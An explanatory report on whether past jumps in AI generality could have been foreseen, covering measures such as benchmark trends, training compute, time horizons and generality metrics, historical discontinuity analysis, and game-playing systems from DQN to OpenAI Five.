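# Could past jumps in AI generality have been foreseen?

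## Narrow and general AI, and three kinds of warning signal

The generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range of tasks it can do, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. For most of the field's history, that range was very narrow. Engineers built one program to play chess and another to translate, and neither could do the other's task. As of the end of 2026, a single model can translate, write software, sit a law exam and solve open problems in mathematics. Much of this increase in generality came in a few transitions, most of which lasted only a year or two. Whether anyone could have foreseen them depends on what people could measure and read beforehand.

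### How the systems learn

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm rather than a programmer sets the weights, adjusting them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake so that its next attempt is slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the early layers of a network that recognises pictures may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

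In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the result, and adjusts to get more reward in future. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, learned partly from the games of professional players and partly by playing against itself, with winning as the reward.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After the words "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Developers build this ability through pretraining, in which the network spends weeks or months predicting what comes next across an enormous collection of text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Predicting text well requires more than spelling, since the next word may depend on a historical fact or the logic of a computer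 program. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor of data. Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, thinks the field's other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. A later stage of reinforcement learning turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions and writes code on request.

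Pretraining loss is the average error in those predictions. If a text has N pieces, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came in position i, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. It is as unsure as a person picking blindly among four options.

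Real changes in loss look very small. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Perplexity therefore fell by roughly 2 percent a year, while the models became far more useful. (Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster.) Some of the added usefulness came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

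Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for instance, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Each question has four answer choices, so blind guessing scores about 25 percent.

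### A Go player and a translator

AlphaGo could beat the best human Go players, but it could not do anything else, such as play chess or read a sentence. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched on its GPT-3.5 model can translate, give advice and write code, and its successors do well in university exams. Any decent Go program would easily beat it at Go, but it is still more general than AlphaGo, because generality depends mostly on the range of tasks a system can do rather than how well it does any one of them.

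Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn the contrast between narrow and general AI into a scale from G.0, a system that can do no tasks, to G.5, one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo is at G.1 because it mastered a single speciality. A Waymo self-driving car is at G.2 because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 is at G.3, which requires success in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. G.4 would require success in a majority of human cognitive domains.

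The scale is too coarse to date a jump in generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic that could operate a web browser and carry out long sequences of actions, also gets G.3, so a system can evidently improve a great deal without changing grade. An older definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on counts a task towards generality only once the system reaches some chosen level of performance on it, so the result depends on the level chosen. By that definition, the language models of 2020 were already very general if a recognisable attempt was enough, but had hardly any generality if they had to match a skilled professional.

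This report discusses generality rather than intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests meant to capture it fail to predict how well a model will summarise a document or write code. We can at least measure breadth and reliability across tasks. That also makes generality a better target for a forecast, which is worth little if no one can later check it.

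### The transitions

Five periods stand out since 2013:

- 2013 to 2019: game-playing systems. Programs trained by reinforcement learning moved from simple video games to Go and then to complex strategy games.
- 2019 to 2020: GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's language models began to handle many tasks from a written prompt, where the usual practice had been to train a separate model for each.
- 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and GPT-4. Models that converse, write code and pass exams reached the general public.
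- From 2024: reasoning models, which are language models that learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.
- 2026: research mathematics. Models solved problems that had been open among mathematicians.

These may not all be jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is progress well above an extrapolation of the earlier trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. A transition can look abrupt to the public even if it is close to that trend.

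### What each kind of signal could show

A leading indicator is a quantity that people can measure before abilities change and that reliably changes first. The candidates are benchmark trends, compute trends and expert forecasts.

Extending a benchmark trend is the simplest method, and it has one famous success. In the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this case as an exception, because most earlier attempts to forecast AI had gone badly. The paper suggests that the choice of targets may be the reason, since "machine intelligence" has no agreed measure comparable to chess ratings.

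But the chess trend could forecast only chess, and a rising rating gave no sign that a program was about to learn to translate. Forecasting breadth requires a benchmark that already covers many subjects, and MMLU comes closer to this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on MMLU in 2020 and that several models scored above 86 percent by 2024. Human experts score around 90 percent. Near that level the trend stops being informative, because nobody can extrapolate a score that has almost reached its maximum. Some of the rise may also be spurious, since test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Even a broad benchmark includes only the tasks its makers thought of.

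Compute is an early signal because companies must order chips and build data centres before they can train a model, so outsiders can often tell that much larger models are coming. Training compute for the most compute-hungry models has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by roughly 3,000. Researchers can also estimate a model's loss before training it by using a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a smooth function of compute, data or model size. But they can't tell from compute or loss alone which tasks a model will be able to do, and a loss forecast for 2020 would not have helped them predict whether the resulting model could do arithmetic.

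Training compute can also be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Some gains of this sort come from better algorithms, and others come from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers, which a chart of training runs does not show.

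According to Sarma and colleagues, a basic limitation of all such extrapolation is that it assumes continuity and therefore cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. That seems right for extrapolating the ability itself, but less clearly right for extrapolating an input such as compute. Compute could grow at a steady rate and still carry models past a point where many new tasks become possible at once. Someone who knew where that point lay could have predicted the year models would reach it, but the point is hard to locate in advance.

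Experts might foresee a jump in generality because they can weigh several trends together, may have seen unpublished results, and can anticipate a change of method that no existing curve reflects. They give their forecasts through surveys, tournaments, and platforms that pool many people's estimates. The record so far suggests caution about all three. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, the median was 2116. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and prediction markets have often moved quickly just after a major model came out. Such shifts are a sensible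 reaction to news, but they give no advance warning of the release that prompted them.

### Judging a signal when the outcome is known

Everyone who looks back at these transitions knows how they ended, and people who know an outcome overrate how predictable it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports an experiment in which students read a short passage about a war between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who weren't told the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those whose passage ended with a line announcing a British victory put it at 57.2 percent. Students falsely told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who weren't told the result.

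The British victory produced the largest gap of 24 such comparisons. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, and all of them went in the same direction. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One group of students rated the relevance of a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." This effect should worry a historian of AI, who has to pick the relevant trend out of dozens.

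The strength of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the study, with 890 participants, and two failures, although other experiments have found hindsight bias in many settings. Picking trends after the event would be a problem even without hindsight bias. If there are 20 unrelated trends to choose from, and each has a 10 percent chance of seeming, by luck, to have pointed to what happened next, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

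Four questions guard against this, and they apply to every transition alike:

1. Was the signal public before the event?
2. Did it favour this path over its rivals?
3. Did anyone write down the right conclusion?
4. How often did the same kind of signal point to something that did not happen?

Publicity is the easiest test to check, since papers and forecasts are dated. It rules out figures that a company released years later, even if they fit well. The test about rival paths is harder to pass. Growing compute in the mid-2010s favored language models, but it equally favored robots and agents in simulated worlds, so by itself it gave no reason to expect the route that AI took. A written conclusion matters because a trend that looks obvious now may not have seemed significant to people who saw it at the time. Russell and Norvig easily pass this test because they published their forecast two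 years ahead, with a date and a measurable target.

False alarms are the easiest thing to forget, because nobody writes histories of jumps that never came. Their weight follows from the rule for updating odds:

odds of a jump after seeing the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if a jump is coming ÷ chance of the signal if none is)

Suppose, for illustration, that jumps begin in one year out of five and the signal appears before 80 percent of them. If the signal also appears in 40 percent of ordinary years, seeing it raises the probability of a jump from 20 to 33 percent. If it appears in only 5 percent of ordinary years, the probability rises to 80 percent. Someone who studies only the jumps sees the same 80 percent record in both cases and can't tell the good indicator from the poor one. Five transitions are far too few to estimate these frequencies precisely, but even a rough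 count of misses helps.

Expert forecasts do badly on this count. People who predict human-level AI have tended to place it some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. Sarma and colleagues call this "moving horizon" bias, but warn that the evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. To the extent that this pattern holds, forecasters are as likely to say "about twenty years from now" in a quiet decade as just before a breakthrough, so hearing that forecast shouldn't change our estimate of how likely a breakthrough is.

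## How to measure a jump in generality

To count a signal's hits and false alarms, we first have to decide which events were jumps. An event's reputation is a poor guide to this, as penicillin shows. It is famous as a medical breakthrough, but *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, found no sudden break in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, even though it cures the disease. The study, last substantially updated in 2020, looked at how often past technologies leapt ahead of their own trends, as a starting point for judging whether AI will.

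### Surplus progress, counted in years

The method starts with a measurable quantity, such as the tonnage of the largest ship. Researchers fit a line or an exponential curve to its past values and extend the curve to the date of the next record. If the record lies above the curve, they convert the surplus into years. For a straight line,

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

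In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and uses "substantial" for both. It also calls a jump "robust" if its researchers judge that the earlier trend was so clear that the new value falls well outside any plausible continuation. They don't count the jumps made by two eighteenth-century cotton gins as robust, even though the gins seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, because records from that period are thin and the researchers may be missing the machines in between.

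Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 contained a substantial jump and 15 contained a large one. Sixty-three events produced 88 substantial jumps, but only ten produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor from 1987.

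AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in about 32 percent of the trends it studied. It chose those trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats that share as a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps in general.

The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the curve fitted to past data. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an ever faster rate, closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

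The intercontinental missile is the most useful case for a forecaster. Planes had been crossing the Atlantic a little faster every few years, and nothing in that record suggested a jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes, but they couldn't enter the record until one could cross the ocean, and a ballistic missile with that range has to fly at about 7,000 knots. As Grace points out, someone watching the rocket trend could plausibly have predicted the jump. The equivalent in AI would be a new method that improves quickly while its results are still too weak to set records.

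AI Impacts' cut-offs suit ships and pyramids better than they suit AI. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a model ten years ahead of the trend would need nearly 10 million times the expected compute. A model two years ahead of its trend would be a major event in AI, but it would not count as a moderate jump under these cut-offs. It makes sense to keep measuring jumps in years ahead of the trend, but without the cut-offs.

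### A smooth record in chess

Computer chess has one of the longest records in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, on which a given difference in rating always implies the same odds of winning. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that a straight line fits the best year-end ratings from 1984 to 2018 well, with no jump of ten or more years' progress. The press treated Kasparov's 1997 defeat by IBM's Deep Blue as a turning point, but Deep Blue was not on this rating list.

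The largest departure is a jump of about four years in 2008. Around that time, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Ratings also rose sharply on other lists that kept their old hardware, so the jump probably came partly from better software and partly from the new computer. An older AI Impacts page dates the same jump to 2007 and gives its size as slightly more than five years. So even with a clean series, the estimate can vary by a year depending on how one reads the data.

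AI Impacts examined one other AI trend, the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to adopt such networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend. But the comparison used only two years of earlier results, which is too short a trend to say much about a departure from it. Most language-model benchmarks have the same problem.

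### Would general AI arrive by a jump?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons for expecting a jump around the time AGI is developed and finds none of them convincing, though it treats the question as open. It starts from the premise that jumps are rare in technology generally, so expecting one in AI requires a reason specific to AI.

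Human evolution provides one such reason. Humans and other apes separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet humans are far more successful, which suggests that a small improvement near the human level could have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as physics, so engineers who aim directly at those abilities may make gradual progress. Much of human success may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than better individual brains.

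Another argument for a jump is that intelligence rests on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will make most of the progress at once. But people have discovered many simple and valuable ideas, and few produced jumps. An intelligence explosion could also cause a jump, if AI improves AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else, though it says it would reconsider if quantitative models of this loop implied very fast growth.

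The argument from thresholds seems stronger to me than AI Impacts allows.

Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in value when it crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if crossing a threshold would be very valuable, people will spend heavily to reach it, until the cost cancels most of the gain. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight but weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. However, this argument holds only if people can see the threshold coming, which is doubtful for a broad gain in AI abilities.

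The general claim that jumps are rare has also weakened. When AI Impacts wrote its review, well before the 2020 counts, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years of progress. After those counts, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Only one argument in the review is directly about breadth. Some people had claimed that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games, was a jump in the ability of one system to play many games. AI Impacts had not checked the claim, but it asked whether anyone had previously tried to improve that ability. If nobody had, a sudden improvement would be weak evidence of how hard progress is.

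### One ability behind many tests

To look for a jump in breadth, we need a quantity to plot. The score on a single benchmark is a bad choice even if the benchmark is a good one, and a standard tool from exam research shows why. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a. Then

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

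If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A larger slope narrows the range of ability over which that chance rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

Suppose that a = 1 for every question on a benchmark, that all the questions are equally difficult, and that the best model gains exactly 2 units of ability each year:

| Year | θ − b | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 2% | |
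| 2 | −1.9 | 13% | 11 points |
| 3 | 0.1 | 52% | 39 points |
| 4 | 2.1 | 89% | 37 points |
| 5 | 4.1 | 98% | 9 points |

Ability rose at the same pace throughout, but someone who extrapolated from the first two years' scores would find a jump of about 2.6 years in year 3, and someone who looked only at the last two years would think progress had stalled.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining many tests. It applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, so that a model's score depends on its ability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope. It estimates all three by finding the values that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through the models between them. The estimates use no release dates,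 so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this method with different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the scale is anchored by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

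The index avoids the worst effects of floors and ceilings, but a higher ECI doesn't necessarily mean a more general model, because two models with the same overall ability can have very different profiles. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The score also depends on the mix of tests. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

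Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that adding many hard coding tests to the collection tilts "general" ability towards coding, so models that are good at code seem to improve faster. Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the faster trend from 2024. The S-shaped formula is also an assumption. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently but leave their ranking much the same.

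### The length of a task

A time horizon has a more natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR estimates it. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, the shortest of which took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted

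chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. With natural logarithms and β = 0.86, a system with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks. This fivefold difference between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter.

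Time horizons are easier to interpret than index points, but they reveal little about breadth because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Measuring breadth would require a separate horizon for each of many fields. Even within one field, how long a task takes depends on who does it. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers.

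Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could raise its horizon across this range and look like a jump on METR's chart.

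An example from Lewis shows how much the size of a jump depends on the axis. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That update added more minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly 13 between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Opus 4.5's.

Estimates for the strongest models are also the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In March 2026 it had corrected a statistical mistake. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older models less. An error like this could easily be mistaken for a small acceleration.

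### Measuring breadth directly

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how much a system can do from how evenly it can do it. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at that difficulty which the system solves. Capability is the area under the resulting curve:

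Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread, Γ = 1 ÷ S. The spread is small if the system solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. For a falling curve, one natural way to calculate it is as a standard deviation:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

An all-rounder that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5. So does a specialist that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, perhaps all the mathematics and none of the history. The all-rounder's spread is 0, so its generality is as high as possible, while the specialist's spread is 5, so its generality is 0.2. By this measure, a system can be very general but rather weak. On one set of letter puzzles, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that a human participant was more general but less capable than a specialised program.

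Because the measure doesn't use a list of subjects, it avoids arguments such as whether algebra and geometry are one domain or two. But it needs a common scale of difficulty, and it's not obvious how to place a Go problem and a translation on the same scale. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a partial solution, in which researchers rate the demands of each task on 18 dimensions and then build a profile of what a model can handle.

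François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, takes a different approach. In 2019 he argued that skill alone is misleading, because developers can obtain almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, for a given level of skill, his measure averages this ratio over many tasks:

difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

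If two programs reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first learned far more efficiently. Learning efficiency fits the part of generality that concerns tasks a system wasn't trained on, but the amount of experience is hard to calculate for a model trained on much of the internet. In practice, researchers tend to test efficiency indirectly with unfamiliar puzzles.

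*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It scores AI out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
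| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. Seven abilities improved, and the number scoring above zero rose from six to nine, so the gain was broad. It was also incomplete, since GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The table covers only two models, so it can't show whether the increase came gradually or in one step.

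In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything new could still earn 9 points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. The rule for combining the scores matters, because adding them makes GPT-5 about twice as general as GPT-4, while multiplying them gives both models zero.

### When does a jump count?

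No single measure is enough to identify a jump in generality, but together the measures suggest a workable standard. Performance should jump above its earlier trend or start improving faster. This change should appear in several unrelated domains and on tasks the system hasn't seen, and it should still appear when performance is measured on a different scale.

The difference between level and slope is easiest to see in a formula. Suppose a measure rises by r units a year until time T. After that,

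value = old trend + c + d(t − T)

The constant c is a one-off rise, equal to c ÷ r years of progress at the earlier pace. The term d is a change of pace. If the pace doubles, so that d = r, the measure will be two years ahead of the old trend after two years, even if no single model stood out. AI Impacts' method would detect the one-off rise but could miss the change of pace. But the two often occur together. Grace noticed sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those trends, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

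A flexible curve fitted to almost any noisy series will show a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore fits eight kinds of curve to only the earlier data and compares how well each predicts later models. Ho and colleagues also tested a simpler detector on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration.

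That error rate is a good reason to require breaks in several domains. If three domains were independent and each had a 38 percent chance of a false alarm, all three would give false alarms together only about 5 percent of the time. Real benchmarks aren't independent, because they test the same models and often reward the same skills. Mathematics and programming both have answers that a computer can check, which makes them convenient targets for reinforcement learning. A break in those two subjects is therefore weaker evidence of generality than a break in, say, mathematics and visual reasoning.

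A test of generality is stronger if it uses a kind of task that nobody prepared the model for. Fresh exam questions rule out memorised answers, but developers may still have trained the model on thousands of similar exams. This criterion is the hardest to check because outsiders rarely know exactly what a company trained on.

Whether a jump appears can also depend on the scale. In the five-year example, the jump disappears if we replace each score p with its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which rise by 2 every year. It's reasonable to require that a jump appear on the scales people already used, such as log-odds, ECI points and the logarithm of the time horizon. Requiring it to appear on every possible scale would be too strict, because stretching the axis in the right places can turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line. Some facts don't depend on the scale, including which model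 ranks higher and how many months passed before a competitor matched it. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones instead of relying on one overall number.

Sceptics can still fairly object that some metric will always show a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. In AI Impacts' data, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Any new invention also takes the number of its own kind from zero to one, which is an infinite proportional increase in an unimportant quantity. With language models, marking answers all-or-nothing instead of giving partial credit can make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

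The same freedom allows people to explain jumps away, because a determined researcher can usually find some related quantity that rose smoothly. Both problems become much smaller if researchers fix the metric before they know the result. It's too late to do that for past transitions, but we can use only measures that researchers were already publishing and trying to improve.

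## Game-playing systems, 2013 to 2019

Between 2013 and 2019, programs trained by reinforcement learning went from playing simple video games to beating professionals at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The learning methods became much more general, but nearly every trained system could still play only one game. Researchers were already tracking Atari scores, Go ratings and training compute, so we can check what people could have predicted from those measures before anyone knew the outcome.

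### From Atari to Dota 2

DeepMind's DQN (Deep Q-Network) learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, from the picture on the screen and the changes in the score. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s. Training pushes each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If a shot scores 1 point, the best follow-up is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Nothing in this rule refers to spaceships or paddles, so it can work for any game with a score.

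Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for seven games. DeepMind's system, DQN, beat all earlier learning programs at six of them and a human expert at three. A 2015 version passed human level on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), though it still struggled with games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to plan far ahead and rarely scores. Although the method was general, *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

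AlphaGo was in one respect a step back, because DeepMind designed much of it for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict their next move 57 percent of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a position. During play, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations, an early form of test-time compute. DeepMind also gave the networks some hand-made information about Go, such as whether a move would start a successful "ladder", a forced chase across the board.

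AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned entirely from self-play, without human games. Two months later, AlphaZero removed most of the remaining design choices specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and the earlier systems had relied on a Go position being equivalent to its rotations and reflections. Neither is true of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped both assumptions and used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except for one parameter that they scaled to the number of legal moves.

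After four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that its developers had refined by hand for years. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each type of game, and the copy that beat Stockfish could not play Go. AI Impacts had not checked the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games. Whether it was depends on whether an untrained program counts as a system.

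StarCraft II and Dota 2 are much harder to learn. Players act in real time, see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions in each game. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in December 2018, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Three months later, OpenAI had a retrained version that surpassed OpenAI Five with a fifth of the training compute. These systems showed that reinforcement learning could work in very long games with hidden information, but each system played only one game. AlphaStar used a separate network for each of StarCraft's three playable races.

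| System | What the method could learn | What one trained network could play |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | Seven Atari games, later 49 | One Atari game |
| AlphaGo (2015) | Go, with human games to study | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go, from self-play alone | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | One of the three |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, with human games to study | One race in StarCraft II |
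| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, from self-play | Dota 2, with a small selection of its characters |

### How far ahead of its trend was AlphaGo?

In spring 2014, a program called Crazy Stone beat a professional Go player who had given it a head start. A *Wired* journalist asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program, when a machine would win without a head start. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. The article's title described Go as a game computers still couldn't win, and the American Go E-Journal (2014) called the report thorough. In 2007, Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had also guessed about ten years. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, about a year and a half after Coulom's guess.

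In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the professional Go player Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described the win as a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. But Silver and colleagues had written only that people had believed such a win was at least a decade away, and such expectations can be wrong even when the trend is clear.

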